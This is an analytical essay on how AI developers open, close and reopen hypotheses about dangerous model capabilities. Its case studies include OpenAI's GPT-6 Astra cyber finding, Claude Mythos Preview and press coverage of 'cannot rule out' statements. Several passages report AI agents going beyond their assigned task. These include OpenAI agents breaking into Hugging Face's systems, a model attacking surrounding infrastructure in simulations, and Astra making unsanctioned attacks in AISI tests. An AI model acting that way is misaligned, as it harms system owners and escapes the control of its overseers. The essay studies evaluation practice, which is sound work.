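The Model B figures assume a 10% chance that a new model gains a capability its predecessor lacked. If Model A had a 15% chance of having the capability, Model B has a chance of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10, or about 24%. If Model A's chance was 40%, Model B's is 46%. The 10% is invented, and a developer would need to justify its own figure, but leaving out this adjustment amounts to assuming that a new model never gains a capability its predecessor lacked.

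On this assumption, even strong evidence of safety weakens quickly. If tests leave only a 3% probability that Model A has a capability, the estimate rises to about 13% for its successor, 29% after three new models and 36% after four. By then the label should change from "leaning towards absent" to "no lean", although nobody has found anything wrong. This is the main reason to give findings an expiry date. If nobody renews a finding, it should lapse to "untested" for the current model, however reassuring it was.

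An expiry date can also be too early. Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive testing every three months, but Anthropic later found that this pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective computing power, whichever came first. A register could likewise normally set expiry dates about six months out and require earlier reviews after specific events.

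Anthropic already has some rules of this kind, which it calls off-cycle updates and refined in version 3.3. It must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that a model it uses only internally is more dangerous, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. Comparing each model with those already analysed is a good design, because it guards against small increases adding up without a new analysis. But only a new model triggers these rules, so they don't require an update before the next scheduled report if someone releases much better tools for an old model or a trial finishes after the launch.

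### Does anyone publish one?

Anthropic publishes several parts of a register. Its policy has a changelog that gives reasons for many of the changes, and it commits to a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of former safety goals, has a format especially close to what a register needs. It keeps each goal's original wording, the date Anthropic set it, its target date and its outcome. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of matching its bug-bounty participants at finding ways past its safeguards by January 2027, and recorded completing it on 6 October.

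These are goals for the company, though, not hypotheses about its models. To follow the AI research question, a reader has to piece together policy versions, system cards, risk reports, outside reviews and a share prospectus. The most important change appeared in the prospectus. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing had also dropped an earlier sentence stating that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A change log would have shown the old and new statements together, with the reason for the change.

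It can be hard to tell whether a published rating has changed. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic argued in February that catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low". METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim. But rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the August rating as staying at "low". A revision between the two reports may explain the difference, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version of the February report. METR published its original and updated reviews with an appendix listing the differences, which is a useful model for a change log.

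None of these documents is a register of hypotheses, but an outside institute could build one from them. The institute would depend on developers for information, as METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. An institute with similar terms could publish each hypothesis's status, date and history, even if it couldn't publish all the evidence.

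Anthropic could also start one itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. In that report, Anthropic could give the November determination an identifier, fixed wording and a review date. It could also name the future models it had in mind, so readers could check the forecast when those models arrive.

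## When should a hypothesis be closed, and when reopened?

Developers have often announced that they couldn't rule out a capability, but they have seldom reported back on what they found. OpenAI reported back on its model GPT-6 Astra after 25 days.

### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to finding

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Critical threshold for cybersecurity, above the High threshold that the company applied to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can do either of these things:

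- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and called the evaluations preliminary. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could delay the release.

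This was a good way to open a hypothesis, because OpenAI named the model, quoted the threshold and listed its precautions. But it did not give scores or say what result would settle the question.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had held back until new security requirements were in place. On 1 September it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September.

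The finding and the release came at almost the same time because OpenAI judged that its safeguards had improved enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. The evidence status therefore moved to "confirmed" while the action status became less restrictive. A single label for both would make these changes hard to follow.

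### What the finding rests on

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated because the model could have seen old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that.

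OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. This result is better evidence than the perfect score, because the model can't have memorised the answers.

The tests closest to the threshold used real, widely deployed software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer it. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating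 system within 12 hours.

These are much better grounds for a finding than a high exam score. The remaining doubt is about the wording of the threshold, which requires "many" targets, while a browser and an operating system are only two. OpenAI's summary of the finding resembles the first condition, but OpenAI did not say how many systems would be enough. The card describes an indicative threshold for each of the main biology tests but none for the cyber tests. OpenAI had written the threshold before testing Astra, but readers can't tell whether it had also decided which results would meet it.

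OpenAI also didn't say which results it already had on 7 August, so outsiders can't tell whether new evidence changed the answer or the company took 25 days to agree on what the old evidence meant. The new version of ExploitBench includes flaws disclosed in August, so some of the evidence was probably new.

The system card's public change log has six entries from September. They cover alignment tests, corrected health scores, two smaller models and a new product, and none changes the cyber finding. OpenAI corrected the health scores 19 days after publication because of a faulty test set-up, which shows that it will revise a published score. It could record a change to a capability finding in the same log.

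### What outside testers confirmed

The only outside test of cyber capability in the card came from Irregular, a security company. The largest suite in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that what it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

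This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding about hardened targets, but Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave the model web access and many helper agents. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened". In Irregular's browser challenge, for example, one of the browser's main defences was switched off, whereas OpenAI reported an attack that got past that defence. Seven failures are also weak evidence, because by the formula for upper bounds they are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on challenges of that kind.

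Irregular confirmed a large jump in ability and did not contradict the designation, but it left the claim about hardened targets unconfirmed. At launch, readers had only OpenAI's word for that claim. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the product names, since the flaws might still be unpatched, but an outside body could have checked the attacks and attested to them.

Three months later, on 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published stronger outside evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models received only an objective, which makes the test relevant to the second condition of the threshold. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that went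 to completion. That puts its success rate on this network above 76% with 95% confidence.

| Test | Run by | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what software does without its source code (best of four attempts) | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking components like those in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Attacks on real software and hardware | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
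| Long attack scenarios (average success) | Irregular | 59% | 27% |
| Zero Energy | AISI | 11 of 11 | No successes |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution about the models' success. The network had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, one standard Windows protection was off, and a faulty setting let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

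AISI's result therefore supports the designation, but some doubt remains, mostly about what "many" and "hardened" mean. More runs on the same network wouldn't resolve that.

### Four ways a hypothesis can end

Astra's hypothesis ended in confirmation. Others end because someone rules the capability out, because the question changes, or because nobody does any more testing. A register should record which of these happened:

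| Ending | What it requires | What it shows about the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A valid success on the real task, or on a proxy with a demonstrated link to it, that meets a criterion fixed in advance | This build has it |
| Ruled out within stated limits | A result below a criterion fixed in advance, on a test that detects the capability in a model known to have it | This build lacks it, for the named users and tools, on the stated date |
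| Superseded | A record of how the threshold or the model changed, and the last answer to the old question | Nothing new |
| Lapsed | The date of the last test, and the reason nobody did another | Nothing new |

Evaluators can confirm a capability quickly in some cases where they can test the real task safely. OpenAI could let Astra attack real software in a laboratory, and a working attack is hard to dispute. In biology, evaluators have to rely on proxies, so confirmation takes longer.

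A hypothesis may be superseded quickly. On 3 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Seventy-five days later, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra did (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The September finding may well have been right about the older model, but anyone who took it as reassurance about OpenAI's models in general would have been wrong within eleven weeks.

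If a developer stops investigating an open hypothesis about Model A because Model B has replaced it, people who can still use Model A face the same unknown risk as before. The hypothesis's entry should therefore give the last estimate for Model A and say whether anyone still has access to it.

A lapsed hypothesis is easy to miss when a developer retires its tests one by one. In the Astra card, OpenAI treats the model as High in biology because it passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests. OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy and is considering retiring them, which would leave the model above the threshold on one test and below it on the other. If OpenAI then stopped investigating, the hypothesis would have lapsed without being ruled out, because retiring a test only removes a source of evidence.

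The biology result wouldn't be enough to confirm the capability either. Astra scored 63% on one of the three tests, below the 80% threshold, and reached 90% only because OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Counting refusals this way is sensible when deciding on precautions, since it shows how good the model might be, but it doesn't show that the model knew the answers it refused to give.

A superseded or lapsed hypothesis should not count as good news. Suppose a developer closes 20 hypotheses in a year. Two are confirmed, three are ruled out, and the other 15 are superseded or lapse. The developer could truthfully announce that it had closed 20 hypotheses and confirmed only two dangers. But if each of the 15 was 25% likely to be true when work stopped, about four of them are probably true. The developer should publish separate counts of confirmed, ruled-out, superseded and lapsed hypotheses.

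### Has anyone withdrawn a precaution?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections in May 2025, it said that it might remove them if it concluded that the model hadn't passed the threshold. It doesn't appear to have announced such a conclusion, and no other developer appears to have publicly withdrawn a precautionary designation because new evidence showed that a model hadn't reached the threshold.

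This could mean the precautions were justified. But developers also have little reason to settle the question once a stronger model is available or if the safeguards are easy to keep, and even a good test may be inconclusive.

For these reasons, the public record reveals little about how often precautionary designations are correct. Suppose developers have made ten of them. If five of the models have the capability, and developers confirm 40% of those cases and never clear a model that lacks it, the public sees two confirmations and no withdrawals. If all ten have it and developers confirm 20% of them, the public still sees two confirmations and no withdrawals.

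At least one well-documented withdrawal of a precaution would be useful. Precautions block some legitimate work, and a developer may hesitate to take one early if it expects never to undo it. But a developer under commercial pressure could use withdrawals to get rid of inconvenient safeguards. Withdrawing a precaution should therefore meet the same standard of evidence as any other claim to have ruled a capability out, and an outside body should confirm that it does.

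OpenAI partly specified what could change Astra's biology rating, writing that "additional validation from wet-lab uplift studies may ultimately change this conclusion". This is better than Anthropic's promise about Opus 4 because it names the kind of study that would matter, but it doesn't say what result would be enough or when to expect one.

### How astronomers retired an asteroid

Astronomers have closed alarming hypotheses in public many times. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was roughly 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and early calculations could not exclude a collision with Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimates of the probability changed quickly:

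| Date in 2025 | Probability of impact |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Above 1% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The chance of a collision rose to 3.1% mostly because the range of possible orbits shrank, rather than because evidence of a collision was growing. Suppose, as a simplification, that the asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is about 1%. New observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although astronomers have only excluded some of the misses. Further observations shorten the line until it no longer includes Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

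Such a rise is common even when the asteroid will miss. If the estimates are accurate, up to a third of the asteroids that reach 1% should later reach 3%. If 3% of that third then hit Earth, that is 1% of the original group, which matches the first estimate. Similarly, a developer whose estimate for a capability goes from 10% to 30% and then to 2% hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Readers will find this easier to accept if they have seen each estimate, with its date and the reason for the change.

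The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had agreed in advance to issue a notification when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. It issued one on 29 January. NASA and the European Space Agency calculated the probability separately and published each update. The European figure peaked at 2.8%, close enough to NASA's to suggest that neither agency had made a serious error.

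On 24 February NASA announced that the asteroid no longer posed a significant threat to Earth in 2032, and gave the remaining probability. It kept open the question of whether the asteroid would hit the Moon, which then had a probability of about 1.7%. Later observations that year raised that estimate to about 4%. An AI developer that closes one hypothesis should likewise keep related ones open until it has assessed them. For instance, if it rules out that a model can help complete novices, it should still assess separately whether the model can help trained biologists.

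The comparison with asteroids is imperfect because better tools can change whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, while better telescopes only show more precisely where an asteroid was already going. Astronomers could announce that 2024 YR4 was no longer a threat and expect this to stay true. When an AI developer rules out a capability, it also has to say what would reopen the question.

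### What should reopen a closed hypothesis

In an earlier example, evaluators ruled out that Model A breaks into a practice network in at least 5% of runs. Their 95% upper bound on its success rate was 3.4%. The entry for that hypothesis could list these conditions for reopening it:

- **Better elicitation:** new prompts or scaffolding make a similar model at least 1.5 times as successful on comparable tasks.
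- **New tools:** Model A gains access to a tool that does part of the job on which it used to fail.
- **Fine-tuning:** someone trains Model A further on relevant material, or its weights leak so that others can.
- **A real incident:** there is credible evidence that Model A helped someone to break into a network with similar defences.
- **A flaw in the test:** someone finds a fault that could have hidden successes.

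The figure of 1.5 comes from the safety margin, since 5% is about 1.5 times 3.4%. Publishing it lets outsiders see when an improvement is big enough to matter. If the upper bound had been 0.5%, the result could still hold after a tenfold improvement, and the developer could ignore most new tools.

Fine-tuning needs a separate condition for reopening a hypothesis because the evaluators may have tested a version that nobody outside the company could alter. If the developer later lets customers train the model on their own data, the old result covers only the original version. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out abilities that its tests did not.

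When an incident suggests that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer should reopen the hypothesis and investigate before marking it "confirmed". If a criminal used Model A during a break-in, for example, the model may have done the hard part, or it may have written an email that the criminal could have written alone. The developer can also build a test based on the incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built simulations in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

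That test measured what the models chose to do, and a clean result of this kind can also need reopening. On 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be right, since the simulations differed. OpenAI had already added a warning to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

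A flaw in a test can undermine a finding that a model has a capability or a finding that it lacks one, depending on whether the flaw raises or lowers scores. OpenAI dropped one measure of AI research ability partly because some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. A low score on such a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than it first appeared. OpenAI also found that a test of protein binding contained a label revealing that only one of five candidates was correct. A model that noticed this could score 20% by guessing, not far below the 30% threshold OpenAI had used, so a high score would have been suspect. When evaluators find a flaw, they should check which closed findings relied on that test and reopen those that the remaining evidence does not support.

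AISI's faulty network setting is a flaw of the second kind. It weakens any claim that the models can break in from outside, but not the finding that they can take over the network once they have reached its internal systems. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version, which is better than throwing out the whole result. The developer could treat a register entry the same way, keeping the part of the finding that the flaw doesn't affect and reopening the rest.

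If every improvement in tools reopened a hypothesis, none would stay closed for long, and a developer can't repeat a large trial every time someone releases new software. It could instead keep a small test of easier tasks, on which the model succeeds about 30% of the time, and rerun it every month with the best tools available. If the score stays near 30%, the finding stands until its expiry date. If the score rises to 45% or more on 100 tasks, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the developer should reopen the hypothesis and run the full test again.

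A developer who reopens a hypothesis should mark it "unresolved" and keep the earlier result visible, because the old test is still evidence about what the model could do with the old tools. If a new tool helps with a step that never held the model back, the probability that the model has the capability may barely change, and the developer can soon close the hypothesis again with a new date.

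## How do reports overstate or dismiss an unresolved hazard?

When a developer marks a hypothesis "unresolved", journalists and critics sometimes tell the public that the danger has been confirmed or ruled out. Developers sometimes do the same when summarising their own tests.

### Strong scores and a reassuring conclusion

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, concluded in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain how they got from their 2025 test results to the claim that their models weren't too dangerous.

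OpenAI wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which implies that o3 could not yet do this. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI thought the first was close to its ceiling, and its model matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to suggest that o3 had the capability, and certainly didn't rule it out.

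He is right that they didn't rule it out, but high scores on written tests are only weak evidence that o3 could help a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI might have had a good argument for "not yet", based on how much practical skill a novice still needs. But it didn't make that argument or say what score would have changed its mind, so "unresolved" would have been a better description. A few months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High after only modest gains on similar tests, which also suggests the question about o3 had been open.

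Google DeepMind explained that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". A model can fall short of that standard and still be dangerous. If novices normally get past a difficult stage 10% of the time and a model raises that to 40%, its help is neither consistent nor complete, but it has quadrupled their success rate. DeepMind mentioned red-teaming but published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, without the human scores that Reed and colleagues later added.

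Anthropic reassured readers about Claude Sonnet 4 partly by comparing it with the more capable Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a less capable model could be dangerous too. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported, without giving scores, that Opus 4 generally did better on three simulated networks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

Companies can also keep using a test after they have stopped trusting it. In reporting on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one set of biology questions had become so easy that it could no longer rule anything out. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on the same test, but did not repeat the warning.

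His evidence on elicitation is more mixed. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on part of a test of AI research ability. METR had scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51, so the gap between the two evaluators was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and there may be a good reason for the difference, but readers who don't know it can't tell whether the low scores reflect the models or the set-up.

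None of the three companies appears to have replied in public. A commenter on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so passing them is weak evidence of real-world usefulness. This is a reasonable argument against concluding that a model is dangerous because it passed the tests, but it also makes the tests weaker evidence for any other conclusion. The same commenter couldn't see why Anthropic considered one Claude 4 model possibly dangerous and the other not.

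Later reports have met some of the complaints:

| Complaint in 2025 | What developers did later |
|---|---|
| They claim that a capability is absent when the tests leave it open | Partly fixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since said that they could not rule out some capabilities. |
| They don't say what results mean | Partly fixed. OpenAI gave indicative thresholds for GPT-6 Astra's main biology tests, but not for its cyber tests. |
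| They don't say what would change their minds | Mostly not fixed. OpenAI named a type of biology study that might, but no result. |
| They allow too few attempts | Partly fixed. OpenAI allows up to 16 attempts on its simulated networks, but the complaint was about tests of AI research. |

The number of attempts comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

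Stein-Perlman himself doubted that better reports would do much, because he didn't expect test results to affect companies' decisions much in practice. But if they do, wrongly ruling out a capability can be expensive. In the earlier calculation, safeguards costing $20 million prevented a $1 billion loss if the capability was real. A developer that treats a 15% probability of the capability as zero and skips the safeguards saves $20 million but accepts an expected loss of $150 million.

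### A warning with nothing to compare it to

Researchers overstated the hazard in 2023, during a dispute about models whose weights anyone can download. Soice and colleagues gave chatbots to three groups of three or four students without scientific training and asked them to investigate how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", including to people with little laboratory experience.

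No group used the internet without chatbots, so the exercise couldn't show what the chatbots added. The students might have found the same information with a search engine. The exercise also tested only whether people could gather information and make plans, but the conclusion was about obtaining a dangerous agent.

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which participants put openly malicious questions to both the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version the researchers had tuned to remove its refusals. This comparison can show what safeguards prevent, but not whether an uncensored model is more useful than a search engine. The researchers still concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models in future "will trigger the proliferation of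 capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents".

The essay *Propaganda or Science* followed the citations on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. The best evidence the essay found was statements by Anthropic, based on data that outsiders couldn't see. The rest of the evidence relied on a single experiment without a control group, so the long list of citations overstated how much research there was.

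The warning concerned future models, which no experiment in 2023 could test, and it might have been right. But the case for it then depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve, and the word "will" makes that forecast sound more certain than it is. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* thought that readers couldn't learn much "either way" about current models from the papers, and that the essay itself understated the case for risk. This seems the fairest reading, because without an internet-only group, the experiments had shown neither danger nor safety.

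The overstatement mattered because people proposed banning open models, which would affect everyone who studies, adapts or builds on them. A ban therefore needs much better evidence than a narrow filter on one product does.

### From "not significant" to "not a risk"

Later studies added the missing comparison. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed them and found no statistically significant benefit from language models. They were right to criticise the 2023 work, but their own conclusions went too far in the other direction:

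| Wording | What it claims |
|---|---|
| In a study by the research institute RAND, groups with a model "did not score significantly higher" | The data from 45 people did not meet a statistical standard |
| "there is not statistically significant uplift" | Almost the same, but phrased as a fact about the models |
| Access to information through current models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" | Any effect is too small to matter |
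| Current models "do not pose an immediate risk" | The danger is absent for now |

The third claim needs a different kind of result from the first. To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers have to say what size would matter and then rule out an effect that large. The studies did not do this, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4 study, could detect only very large effects.

Peppin and colleagues also count studies in a way that favours the null result. They write that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, yet they list Anthropic's result for Claude 3 as "minor uplift" of unclear significance. Even three clear null results would be weak evidence against a real effect if the studies were small. If each had a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, all three would miss it about 34% of the time. Pooling the effect sizes would use more of the evidence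 than counting significant results.

The word "significant" causes part of the trouble, because it means "hard to explain by chance" in statistics and "large" in everyday use. Peppin and colleagues quote a US national commission that said in January 2024 that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon. A reader can't tell whether the commission meant that the increase was small or that nobody had demonstrated one.

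The paper has a better argument for low immediate risk, which doesn't depend on null results. Getting information is only an early step towards an attack, and later steps require materials, equipment and practical skill. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access. People who worry about AI use the same estimates, because a model that replaced some of the skill could enlarge that group. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a model can do this, which laboratory trials such as the one by Hong and colleagues can test.

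### Claude Mythos Preview: a leap or hype?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers found them. In a technical post, Anthropic's security researchers called this "a watershed moment".

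The maintainers of OpenBSD and other software had already patched some of the serious flaws the model found, so its ability to find such flaws was established. It was still unclear how much better the model was than earlier ones, and whether it could break into a well-defended organisation.

Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "we were played". He objected that Anthropic had made the test easier by switching off a protection called sandboxing, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models.

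AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supports his point about easy conditions. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

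The evidence about freely available models is weaker. Epoch AI reports a claim by the startup AISLE that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented, but recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program. Curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, is a better example. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools before, and Mythos found just one more flaw, of low severity. This suggests that earlier tools could already find most of what Mythos could.

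Critics and supporters could cite the same score when arguing about whether progress was incremental. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, describes Mythos's 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark as solid incremental progress over Claude Opus 4.6's 66.6%. But the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. A benchmark also can't show a large gain once models are close to the maximum score.

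Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones. The benchmarks mostly measured exploit development, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on its ability to find flaws was less clear. Participating organisations reported many more serious flaws after April, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and more searching with any good tool finds more flaws.

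Anthropic's claim of a leap was right about exploits but unproven for discovery. Marcus was right that the evidence didn't show an immediate threat to defended systems, but "incrementally better" understated the improvement in exploits.

Some people were also discussing different builds of Mythos. AISI received a newer build after its first report. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this build completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 completions on the company network could easily be chance, but the result on the second network is harder to attribute to chance. Epoch AI found that critics who saw little difference between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had often relied on scores from the early build, and that they were roughly correct about that build.

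In May, debate turned to METR's estimate that Mythos could do software tasks that take people at least 16 hours. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model succeeds at such tasks only half the time and that the estimate covers only software. Both are good arguments against the idea that AI is about to replace most workers. They are less reassuring about hacking, where an attacker can often try again after a failure. Mythos also succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber tests.

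Marcus predicted that Mythos would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid online work. More people on both sides should make predictions like this, which anyone can check against a published score.

### What the press did with "cannot rule out"

Journalists covered AISI's April report very differently. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, doesn't mention that the tests had no defenders. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* opens with AISI's inability to tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, gives both the result and its limit by adding just two words, "weakly defended".

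Commentators can also credit a model with abilities that nobody has measured. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI and Global Security* repeats a company founder's claim that the model can, if necessary, linger "undetected indefinitely". AISI's test couldn't support this claim because nobody was trying to detect the model.

OpenAI's statement about Astra on 7 August is a cleaner test of the press, since the original was short and explicit. OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and that it was pausing those internal activities that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*, Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, and Security Buzz's *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra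 Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability* all kept some doubt in the headline. Axios, which had the story first, did not:

| Outlet | Doubt in the headline? | Doubt in the text? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | No | Yes, quoted | It called the unresolved finding "a designation" |
| Asharq Al-Awsat | Yes, "possible" | Yes, quoted in full | "Expert assessments" became "outside expert assessments" |
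| Tarre | Yes, "may" | Yes, and explained | Nothing important |
| Security Buzz | Yes, "can't rule out" | Yes, quoted | The limited pause became a general one |

These outlets reported the main caveat better than press critics might expect, though four articles are too few to generalise from. The mistakes were mostly in details that affect how strong the evidence seems. For example, a reader who thinks outside experts assessed Astra will give the finding more weight. Security Buzz also confused OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity thresholds. Tarre did best by stating explicitly that OpenAI had not definitively classified Astra at the Critical level.

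OpenAI's own wording became stronger too. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, which is a stronger claim than being unable to rule it out. OpenAI may have had such evidence from the start, since it had already mentioned strong performance, but a reader who compared the two posts couldn't tell whether the evidence or only the phrasing had changed. OpenAI later decided that Astra did meet the threshold, but it was still inaccurate in August to report the finding as settled.

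### Who gains from each error

A company that wants to launch a product has a reason to read unclear results as reassuring, and competition adds to the pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if it couldn't control them. Axios quotes the company's argument that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections.

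A company may well be right that stopping alone would make things worse, but that is an argument about what to do, and it would hold whether the model was harmless or dangerous. The company can honestly make this argument while saying that its model may be dangerous, but it shouldn't treat the argument as evidence that the model is safe.

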